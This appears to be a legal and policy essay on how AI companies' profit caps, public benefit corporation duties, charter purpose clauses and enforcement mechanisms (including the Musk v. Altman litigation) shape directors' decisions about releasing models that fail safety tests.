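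Under OpenAI's arrangement, money above the limit would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In the first example, the fast launch gives the nonprofit a 60% chance of receiving 50, or 30 on average, while the careful launch gives it nothing. In total, the fast launch is still worth 90 and the careful launch 80. The nonprofit's directors cannot keep the money for themselves, but a board that expects to do a lot of good with it could still persuade itself that the fast launch is right.

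### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a milder limit called the Windfall Clause. An AI company would make a binding promise, long before it had such profits, to give away part of anything it earned above a very high threshold. A threshold of 1% of the world's economic output would be more than $1 trillion a year. No company has ever made that much profit in a year, so the promise costs a company little when it signs.

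The main purpose of the clause is to share the wealth from AI. Its effect on owners' choices depends on how much they have to give up. Suppose the owners in the huge market had to give away half of any return above 100. A successful fast launch would leave them with 125. Its expected return would be 75, so they would prefer the careful launch at 80. If they had to give away only a fifth, the fast launch would have an expected return of 84, and they would prefer it. The clause has no effect on them below the threshold.

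### Investors who profit outside their shares

Weiss doubts that profit caps affect the investors who matter most to AI companies. Large technology firms often invest for what he calls strategic reasons, such as early access to a startup's technology or new demand for their own products. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

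A cap on the return from shares does not by itself limit payments from a share of revenue, and an investor who receives such payments gains from every early sale. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and also receives a share of its revenue. In 2026 the companies agreed to limit those payments to a total of $38 billion, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. The change should save OpenAI about $97 billion through 2030, which implies payments of about $135 billion under the old terms, or about ten times what Microsoft invested.

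Founders and managers can have outside interests too. Weiss refers to reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the fusion energy startup Helion. The terms of such a deal may be fair, but it still gives someone with a stake in the other company a way to benefit from OpenAI's growth that a cap on equity does not limit.

A cap with a broad enough definition of "return" could cover some of these payments. It would be much harder to set a monetary value on early access to a new model, or on the advantage of keeping that model from a competitor.

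### When the safer choice is a gamble

Weiss's other main objection is that a cap can turn owners against safety measures that would have paid for themselves. He imagines a startup with an expected sale value of $100 million and two equal owners, only one of them capped. Each can veto safety decisions. The managers propose a safety feature that has a 50% chance of raising the sale value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average, the feature adds $5 million.

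The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and supports it. The capped owner's interest depends on the level of the cap.

| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout without the feature | Average payout with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Loss of $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | Gain of $2.5 million |

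With a cap of $50 million, the owner gains nothing from the good outcome but bears the full loss from the bad one, and so has a financial reason to veto the feature. With the lowest cap, the owner is indifferent, and a little concern for the public would be enough for the owner to support it. The highest cap has no effect because profit never exceeds it.

The arithmetic is right, and it applies to any gamble. If the proposal were a reckless early launch with the same odds and payoffs, the owner with the $50 million cap would have the same reason to veto it. Owners close to their cap avoid risk to the company's value, and whether this helps the public depends on which option is riskier. Finishing tests before a launch usually protects the company's existing value, so capped owners should tend to support it. Expensive safety research with an uncertain commercial benefit looks more like Weiss's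 example, in which a capped owner has reason to veto the proposal.

Weiss also argues that capped owners have less reason to give up money now for a more valuable company later. An owner already near the cap would gain little from ten more years of careful growth. OpenAI's original cap was the same multiple whether an investor waited five years or twenty, and most people would prefer to receive the same sum sooner. The reported 20% annual increase would have reduced this incentive to hurry by raising the maximum payout while investors waited. It would also have made the cap less likely to limit what investors received.

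### Raising money and hiring

A cap makes a company harder to finance. Venture capital funds expect most of their startups to fail and rely on a few very large successes to cover the losses. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and nine return nothing. If the tenth caps returns at 10 times the investment, the fund can at best recover its $100 million. With a cap of 100 times, it could make a profit of up to $900 million. The single-digit caps that Altman mentioned would suit only investors who thought OpenAI was unlikely to fail, or who wanted something besides a financial return.

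Startups also use shares to recruit people they could not otherwise afford. Weiss expects that staff with a capped stake would go elsewhere or ask for higher salaries, leaving less money for research. The public may lose too if the company's rivals are less careful, because those rivals could then build the most advanced systems.

OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides. It raised billions of dollars under its profit cap, including from Microsoft, and became a leading AI developer. Weiss replies that few startups have founders famous enough to get such terms. As OpenAI's need for money grew, its investors gained bargaining power and used it to demand changes.

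A cap might also influence who invests. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, suggests that OpenAI wanted to attract people who shared its long-term aims and not only those seeking the highest return. Its first investors included the charitable foundation of the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman. This effect could be valuable even if returns never reached the cap, but it weakens once a company needs more money than sympathetic investors can supply. Weiss, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), suggested that unusual structures like OpenAI's may work better as publicity for a company's concern about safety than as a way to enforce it. This description fits a cap that is too high to limit returns.

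### If AI profits become enormous

Defenders of the cap reply that they meant it only for extraordinary success. Altman said in 2020 that AGI might let one company capture almost all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In 2023 he listed the cap among OpenAI's safeguards in testimony before Congress. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from law and AI experts and former OpenAI employees, quotes his 2020 remark and warns that removing the cap could transfer vast wealth from humanity to shareholders.

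The 2025 exchange of excess profits for a 26% stake shows why the size of the profits matters so much. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its old caps, so the table uses an illustrative cap of $1 trillion on the combined returns of investors and staff. It leaves out the warrant, any later sale of new shares and anything the nonprofit might have received before the others reached their caps.

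| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's amount under the cap | Nonprofit's amount with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with the stake if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and better with the cap if it is worth more. The warrant would reduce the stake's disadvantage at higher valuations, though OpenAI has promised only "significant additional equity" without giving an amount.

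Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a field with many strong competitors. Competition may well keep any single company's profits below the old caps, but if investors were confident of that, they had little reason to insist on removing the caps. Weiss, who is generally skeptical of caps, accepts that the reported pressure from investors suggests OpenAI's cap was low enough to matter.

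### Sharing the money and restraining the company

The possibility of trillion-dollar profits is a good reason to decide early who will receive them, but a weaker reason to think that a cap makes AI safer. *Not for Private Gain* treats the cap mainly as a way to share wealth, and relies on the nonprofit's control of the company to protect the public from dangerous decisions.

A profit limit does not require a board to hold back a model that has failed a safety test. The board might release the model because the company needs revenue from a contract to pay for staff and computing power, or because its managers want to beat a rival. If the model then caused serious harm, giving any excess profit to charity would do little for the victims.

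A company with no profit limit could have a strict rule against releasing such a model and give an independent person the power to enforce it. Its owners would bear the full cost of waiting, so they would have a strong reason to get the rule changed or the person replaced. A cap could weaken that reason by reducing how much they would gain from a release. Weiss advises policymakers to look beyond the formal structure and find out who controls a company's decisions and receives its money in practice. The agreement that OpenAI's investors signed, which Frazier quotes, put the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors in 2024 still made their money conditional on a restructuring that would end the cap.

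## What a purpose clause requires of directors

A profit limit changes what owners can earn, but directors still decide whether to release a model. A purpose clause determines which interests they may consider in that decision and which they must. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and their purpose clauses follow that state's law.

### Delaware's balancing duty

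Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect on people, communities or other interests, or a reduction in negative effects on them, so making AI systems less dangerous would qualify. Benefits to stockholders as stockholders do not count.

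Section 365(a) requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The people affected need not be customers or staff. For an AI developer, they could include patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's model. The statute does not give any of these interests a particular weight.

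Section 365(b) protects the directors. When a decision involves this balance, they meet their duties to the company and its stockholders as long as the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company is meant to benefit.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock creates a conflict only where it would in an ordinary corporation, so a director with $100 million in shares can usually vote to release a model and still count as disinterested. If directors have no conflict, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This classification matters because a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty.

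That last protection became automatic in 2020. Before then, a company had to write it into its charter. The 2020 amendments also made the form easier to adopt and to abandon, by cutting the vote needed to turn an ordinary corporation into a PBC, or the reverse, from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020).

A charter can require a heightened vote to weaken the company's mission, but few do. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, cites Dammann's 2024 study of all 19 PBCs then trading on US markets. Only four had this requirement, although 13 of the other 15 required a heightened vote to change other parts of their charters.

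### The model act in other states

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and many states have since followed a model act promoted by the nonprofit B Lab. A benefit corporation under this act must pursue a general public benefit, whether or not it also names a specific one. The New Hampshire Legislature's *SB215* (2014) defines general public benefit as a material positive effect on society and the environment, taken as a whole and assessed against a third-party standard. A company that built safe AI but badly polluted a river could have trouble meeting that definition.

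Directors under the model act must consider how their actions affect several groups. In the D.C. Code's *Standard of conduct for directors*, these include shareholders, customers, local communities, and workers at the company and its suppliers. On paper, considering an interest is less demanding than balancing it. Directors can study the danger a release poses to the public, record it in the minutes and go ahead.

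The model act has stricter reporting rules than Delaware. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) contrasts Delaware with states that require third-party evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the public benefit, and public annual reports. A Delaware PBC has to report only to its stockholders, once every two years. The report must compare the company's results with its objectives, but the board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

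Minnesota has a more demanding rule. The Minnesota Statutes' *Standard of Conduct for Directors* (2016) forbids directors to give shareholders' financial interests "regular, presumptive, or permanent priority". They may give another interest that kind of priority only if the company's articles identify it. An AI developer could therefore put safety first in its articles, and its directors could not regularly put profit first. However, a single decision in favor of profit might still be lawful because it does not establish a regular priority, and one such decision could be enough to release a dangerous model.

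### Missions in an ordinary corporation

The best-known case on the limits of an ordinary corporation concerns craigslist, the classified ads website. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company and ran it largely as a community service. It sold no advertising to third parties and charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay bought a 28.4% stake in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later.

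Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several measures, including a poison pill, a plan that makes it very costly for anyone to buy more than a set share of a company. They argued that after they died, eBay might buy control from their heirs and abandon craigslist's culture of public service.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor Chandler struck down a poison pill adopted by craigslist's directors. He said he admired their wish to serve communities, but he held that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation could not use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximizing its value for stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote, noting that the directors had chosen that corporate form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

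The ruling still lets an ordinary board do a great deal for a mission if it has a plausible business reason, but the board is vulnerable if it admits that stockholders will lose money in the long run. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its free listings. He accepted that, under the business judgment rule, courts do not question rational judgments that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. But courts examine defensive measures such as poison pills more closely, and Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to show that their culture made craigslist more profitable. Chandler also found that they had really adopted the pill to punish eBay.

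The business reason must concern the company itself. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that directors should count the harm their company does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. According to *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024) by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board, directors must maximize the long-term value of the corporation they serve. If an accident would cost an AI developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the $50 billion counts under this duty only to the extent that it eventually affects the developer.

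An ordinary board may not ignore safety, though. Delaware directors must maintain systems for monitoring risks that are critical to the company, and failing to try is a breach of loyalty. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) argues that product safety is becoming one of these risks, citing a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a total of $6 million over addictive design that harmed a teenager. The monitoring duty requires directors to pay attention to a failed safety test, but it does not determine how they should respond.

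### Selling the company

An ordinary board has less freedom when it sells control of the company. Under a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors must then seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Bainbridge's *The Geography of Revlon-Land* quotes the court's comparison of these directors to auctioneers. If an AI developer's board accepted a lower bid because the buyer promised to keep its safety team, stockholders could sue.

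Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a common example of this duty. Musk agreed to pay $54.20 a share, about 38% more than the price before news of the deal. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) estimates that the other stockholders gained about $10.3 billion. Twitter's leaders negotiated no extra protection for staff who might lose their jobs, and nothing to preserve the company's stated mission and values. Within about a week of taking over, Musk dismissed roughly half of Twitter's 7,500 employees.

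Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the Revlon duty did not prevent Twitter's leaders from negotiating better severance pay for employees. The leaders could have insisted on it because, until they signed the sale agreement, they were free to refuse to sell and keep their poison pill in place. Giving $50,000 to each of 3,700 dismissed employees would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other stockholders' gain.

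Others were less surprised. The National Law Review's *Horror! Horror! Scholars Accuse Twitter Directors of Putting Stockholders First* points out that Delaware law limits how far directors may consider stakeholders. Experts cited in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale 'overstated'* (Hinks, 2023) also argue that other interests will come second as long as the law puts shareholders first. If the law is the main obstacle, one that allows directors to consider other interests should produce different deals.

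Bebchuk and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100 companies that were acquired between 2000 and 2019 and were subject to constituency statutes, state laws that let directors consider groups other than shareholders. The companies' leaders generally disregarded those groups when negotiating the terms of the sale. These laws do not require directors to balance interests, as Delaware's PBC statute does, but the study suggests that legal permission is not enough to protect other groups when directors and managers stand to gain from a high price.

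The first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, needed cash. It accepted a $20 million rescue from its two largest lenders, whose ownership rose from roughly 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, the law firm that represented one of the lenders. Minority stockholders sued, arguing among other things that the committee of directors handling the deal had not properly checked the market for better terms.

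The court dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors selling control cannot aim only for the best price, because they must balance all three interests in section 365(a) (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the court also raised the possibility of a special form of closer review for PBCs, but relied on the protection in section 365(b) instead. The court interpreted a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve to mean one that amounts to corporate waste, which is very hard for a plaintiff to prove.

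A PBC board can therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer who will look after the mission. The ruling does not establish how much weight the board must give the mission, because the plaintiffs complained mainly about money and did not challenge the board's balancing as a whole. The same protection would probably cover directors who considered the mission carefully and then took the highest bid.

### Permission and obligation

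The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote in its summary of *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. Directors must weigh the public benefit, and they would break section 365(a) if they never discussed it, but the result is almost entirely up to them. They can give up profit for the mission, but the statute does not require them to give up any particular amount.

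Permission is still useful to a board that wants to be careful. The board can record its real reason for a delay without inventing a business case, and it has a defense if stockholders sue. But a board that wants to put profit first can use the same freedom. In an interview with Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, worried that boards can invoke several competing aims to protect their decisions from real scrutiny.

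A mission-only clause goes further by forbidding directors to consider stockholders' financial interests on a particular subject, such as safety. OpenAI gives its mission priority in safety and security decisions. An ordinary corporation might be able to adopt a similar rule, since the Delaware Court of Chancery discussed in *McRitchie* how a charter could depart from the usual duties. The charter could limit the company's purpose, restrict the powers of the company or its directors, or tailor the directors' fiduciary duties directly.

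The practical difference is in the reasons directors may give. A PBC director may argue that a delay would cost stockholders too much, because stockholders' interests are part of what the director must balance. Under a mission-only clause for safety, the same argument would be evidence that the director had broken the rule.

### One failed test under four charters

Suppose an AI company's new model fails an internal safety test. Fixing the problem would take six months and cost the company $2 billion in profit. Releasing the model now would be legal, but the directors estimate a 10% chance that it would lead to a serious accident, which would cost the company $5 billion and the public $50 billion. Fixing the problem would remove this risk.

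Waiting therefore saves the company $500 million on average, but after the cost of the delay, its stockholders are $1.5 billion worse off. Waiting also saves the public $5 billion on average.

| Charter | May the directors wait? | Must they wait? | May they release the model to avoid losing $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Yes, with a plausible benefit to the company | No | Yes |
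| PBC | Yes, even if only the public benefits | No | Yes, after weighing the other interests |
| L3C | Yes, if this serves its charitable purpose | Not under the statute alone | Possibly, but it puts L3C status at risk |
| Company with a mission-only clause for safety | Yes | Only if the mission requires it | No |

In the ordinary corporation, the directors would take a legal risk if they recorded that they were giving up $1.5 billion of stockholders' money purely to protect the public. But they could easily estimate that angry customers and new regulation would raise the company's own loss from an accident to $25 billion. Waiting would then save the company $2.5 billion on average, which is more than the delay would cost. A court would be unlikely to question an informed estimate of this kind. The directors are also free to release the model, but they may not stop monitoring safety in order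 to avoid hearing about such problems.

The PBC's directors can delay the release without relying on the higher estimate. They can accept that stockholders will lose $1.5 billion because the public will gain more. They can also go ahead with the release because they decide that the $2 billion matters more, provided that they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. Section 365(b) would probably still protect them if the risk of an accident were 10%, but it might not if they expected a catastrophe to be almost certain, because the release could then be too irrational.

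An L3C's manager can delay releasing the model if this serves the company's charitable purpose, even if members lose money. Releasing it just to earn $2 billion would be evidence that producing income has become a significant purpose, but one decision might not prove this, because Vermont's tests apply to the company as a whole. Even if it did, the company would become an ordinary LLC and could keep selling the model, unless its operating agreement required it to wait.

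A mission-only clause requires the directors to leave the stockholders' $2 billion out of the decision. On these facts they would normally wait, because the only consideration left is a 10% chance of serious harm. They could still release the model if they sincerely believed that doing so was safer than waiting, perhaps because it would replace an older model that has a worse fault.

The clause has two weak points. Directors might argue that the $2 billion would serve the mission by paying for safety research, rather than simply benefit stockholders. A ban on considering stockholders' interests does not clearly rule out this argument. Managers could also describe the failed test as a product quality problem, so that the ordinary balancing duty applies instead. The founders would need to define what counts as a safety decision and who has the final say on that.

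### Purposes that support either decision

The effect of a mission-only clause also depends on what the mission is. If it is "the long-term benefit of humanity", the directors could cite it as a reason to delay releasing a model, because a faulty model might injure people and the company may be unable to undo the damage. They could also cite it as a reason to release the model, because doing so would speed up medical research or stop a less careful rival from taking the lead. The directors could make either argument sincerely, and the phrase gives them no basis for choosing between the two. A court would therefore struggle to find that either decision betrayed the mission.

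For this reason, Latsonas doubts that OpenAI's stated fiduciary duty to humanity can bind it. He contrasts that duty with the one in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, where a New York court found that a businessman had wronged his partner by secretly taking a valuable lease for himself. The court had to consider only one partner and one lost opportunity, while humanity includes both the patients who might benefit from an early release and the people whom an accident would hurt.

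Other PBCs have purposes that are just as hard to fail. Variant cites Veeva, which promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and Vital Farms, whose six public benefits include "bringing joy to our customers". Almost any successful company could make the same claims. Variant recommends that AI developers adopt a purpose that a court can check against the facts, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

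The charter would need careful wording. If it only requires the company to carry out the evaluation, the directors in the example have already complied and can release the model. A charter that forbids the release of any model that fails would require them to wait, whatever they think about humanity's long-term interests.

A rule this specific could become outdated as models change. The company would then have to amend its charter to replace the test, which would give stockholders a chance to weaken the rule. The charter could instead let a named independent evaluator update the test, but the company's safety would then depend on the evaluator's judgment and on who appoints it. Founders could also keep a broad purpose alongside the specific rule to cover dangers they had not foreseen, but directors facing those dangers would again have little obligation to wait, even though they would be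 allowed to.

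## Who can enforce a purpose clause

A purpose clause puts legal pressure on directors only if someone can sue over it and has a reason to. The people most exposed to an unsafe AI system usually cannot sue, and most of those who can are owners, who might lose money by winning.

### Stockholders of a Delaware PBC

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. As Open Casebook points out, Delaware sets no minimum holding at ordinary corporations for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf.

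The older text in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold only to derivative suits. Since 2020 the threshold has covered every action to enforce the balancing duty, so a small stockholder cannot avoid it by suing individually.

The 2% rule is hard to meet at a large private company. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 as $852 billion. Stockholders in a private company of that value would need shares worth about $17 billion to bring a balancing claim, compared with $2 million if the company were listed. A stockholder who wants to bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, must also have owned shares when the board made the decision, so an investor cannot buy shares after a dangerous release and then bring such a suit over it.

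Section 367 does not list remedies. Delaware's Court of Chancery can issue injunctions, so in principle it could block a transaction or order directors to reconsider a decision that ignored the public benefit. Damages are less likely, because a charter can excuse directors from paying for most failures to balance the public benefit against other interests. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, not to the people its product had harmed.

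The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* lost, and nobody appears to have won a balancing claim since. The lack of cases may be partly because few investors would want to bring one. A fund with 2% of an AI developer would be spending money on lawyers to make its own investment less profitable. A charity that owned shares would have a better reason to sue, as would employees who pooled their shares because they were worried about safety.

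### Benefit enforcement proceedings

The model act that many states follow allows only one kind of lawsuit against a benefit corporation or its directors for neglecting the public benefit, called a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company itself can bring the proceeding, as can a director, holders of 2% of a class of its shares, or owners of 5% of its parent company. States that adopted the act have changed some of these details.

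The company's articles or bylaws can also give others the right to sue. An AI developer's founders could name a safety charity or research institute that owns no shares. Delaware's section 367 has no such option, so founders there would have to give the outsider enough stock to qualify or write its rights into a separate contract.

Under the model act, a benefit corporation does not owe money damages for failing to pursue or create a public benefit. A successful plaintiff could get a court order requiring the company to, for example, publish an overdue report or consider a group of people it had ignored. Benefit corporation laws date back to 2010, but no plaintiff appears to have won a benefit enforcement proceeding in a reported case.

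### L3C members and state officials

Vermont's L3C sections do not create a special right to sue or make any official responsible for checking companies, so members must rely on their operating agreement and ordinary LLC law. A member can claim that a manager who puts income ahead of the charitable purpose broke the agreement, but only if the agreement is clear about which comes first. A foundation can also enforce the contract for its program-related investment, usually by demanding its money back.

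In Illinois, the attorney general supervises L3Cs and their managers, because the state's L3C statute treats them as trustees under its Charitable Trust Act. In Vermont, a court could decide that a company no longer met the L3C tests, but the company would continue as an ordinary LLC. Reported cases on whether a company still meets the tests are hard to find, perhaps because losing L3C status has so little effect.

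### Attorneys general

Attorneys general have much stronger powers over charities. In California, the attorney general can ask a court to stop or correct a breach of charitable trust, or to award damages for it. A charitable trust exists when someone commits property to a charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property must then use it for that purpose.

Courts have used these powers forcefully. *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026) cites a 2018 case in which a California court removed the directors of a veterans' charity and appointed a receiver to run it. In a 2013 case, directors of another veterans' charity left under a settlement. After financial misconduct by the head of the J. Paul Getty Trust, an independent overseer monitored the trust's operations. These precedents are more useful against people who misuse a charity's money than against a board that takes too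 much risk with an AI model in good faith.

An attorney general's power also depends on what rights the charity has. Suppose a charity holds 26% of an AI developer's shares and has no other rights over it. The attorney general can investigate whether the charity's directors voted those shares to further its purpose, and can ask a court to replace them if they did not. But the charity cannot stop the developer from releasing a model, so the attorney general cannot make it do so. If the charity also has a contractual right to block releases, the attorney general can insist that its directors seriously consider using it. This is why the terms that OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general in 2025 matter.

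Delaware's PBC provisions give the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but that would be an extreme response to a disputed safety decision.

### Donors and founders

Attorneys general have limited staff and many charities to supervise, so some courts also let other people sue. In *Holt*, a 1964 case about a medical college, the California Supreme Court allowed trustees to enforce a charitable trust and suggested that certain donors also had an interest in it. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over money it had given for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, after the university failed to appoint someone with the required qualifications.

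These cases helped Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who sued the company and its leaders in 2024. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he could enforce any charitable trust his donations had created. OpenAI had argued that Musk lost his legal interest by giving through intermediaries, including funds that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and recommend charities later. The judge disagreed, partly because the intermediaries had followed his instructions (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

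A donor still has to show that the gift had a specific purpose. For example, a donation to a university creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for general use. Musk said he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI denied this, and the judge left the dispute for trial. A donor who wants to protect a safety rule would be wise to put it in the gift agreement.

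### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January order. In September 2017, as the founders discussed how to raise more capital, he told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote privately that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to it.

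Musk argued that this broke a charitable trust. In March 2025 the judge refused to immediately block OpenAI's planned restructuring. She indicated that the case would depend on whether his donations had created such a trust (Fortune, 2025). By the time of the trial, Musk's two main remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at someone else's expense (Fortune, 2026). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

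In his April 2026 filing, Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business. The two men would have had to give their equity to the nonprofit, and Microsoft would have had to return its gains. Musk said he wanted none of this money for himself. The Free Press Journal puts the damages sought at $150 billion.

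Musk also asked for a permanent order holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, including safety-first development. The court would have continued to supervise future product releases that affected these commitments, with penalties for contempt. A federal judge might then have had to rule on whether OpenAI could release a particular model. OpenAI complained that Musk had proposed his remedies too late and called them a "legal ambush".

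The court never had to consider any of these remedies. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

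Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for these claims as August 2021 and August 2022, and for a third claim as November 2021. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. But Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit arm's terms in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk publicly described OpenAI as "essentially captured by Microsoft".

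Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that under the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether the claims were filed in time, and had to stop if they were late. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same point to the Daily Journal. The result therefore does not establish that OpenAI's conversion was lawful, or that Musk would have won if he had sued earlier.

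Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He could not do so immediately in the usual way because other claims in the lawsuit, mainly about competition law, were still undecided. On May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq, whose account covers filings up to August 10, 2026, found that she had not yet done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (An appeal that xAI, Musk's own AI company, filed that summer concerns a separate case about trade secrets.)

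On July 1 the judge appointed a mediator for all claims without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). A settlement could end the dispute before an appeals court considers it. If the case reaches the Ninth Circuit, the jury's verdict may not help OpenAI much. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a reviewing court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's findings instead.

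The case exposes a problem with relying on donors. A company can drift from its mission over many years, but the time limit for suing starts when the donor discovers a breach or should have discovered it. If a charity creates a for-profit arm and promises to control it, a donor who sues immediately may have little harm to show, but one who waits until investors have taken over may miss the deadline.

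Few donors could afford such a case, and Musk had a commercial reason to bring it because his company xAI competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival's complaint can still be correct, but a mission is poorly protected if its enforcement depends on a rival happening to be a former donor.

### The public

Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce a purpose clause under any of these forms. Directors of a Delaware PBC owe the public no duty that it could enforce. California's courts also worry that charities could face endless lawsuits if anyone could sue them, although in *Holt* they accepted that trustees pose less of this risk.

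People injured by an AI system can sue for their own losses under other laws, such as those on defective products, without relying on a purpose clause. But they generally have to wait until the harm has happened, while a purpose clause is most valuable before a release. Someone who reads that a developer plans to release a model that failed its safety test cannot sue to make the directors reconsider.

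### Benefit reports

Public reporting gives outsiders some influence even if they have no right to sue. Customers can leave a company that breaks its promises, employees can resign and journalists can ask questions, but they all need reliable information first.

The report that a Delaware PBC owes its stockholders every two years is a poor source of evidence, because the board chooses what to measure. Suppose an AI developer's board has promised that the company will publish 20 safety papers. The board can accurately report that the company published 25 and leave out a model that failed its safety test. Even if the report mentions the failure, stockholders may read about it more than a year after the model's release.

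Section 366 of the Delaware Code lets founders use the charter or bylaws to require more frequent reports, publication of those reports, or certification by an outside body. The section sets no penalty for a company that fails to report.

The model act requires companies to report publicly each year against a third-party standard, but they can usually do the measuring themselves, and the act does not require an audit. In a 2015 study, the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had complied. That figure may be out of date, but a rule that companies could ignore so easily is a weak basis for judging AI safety.

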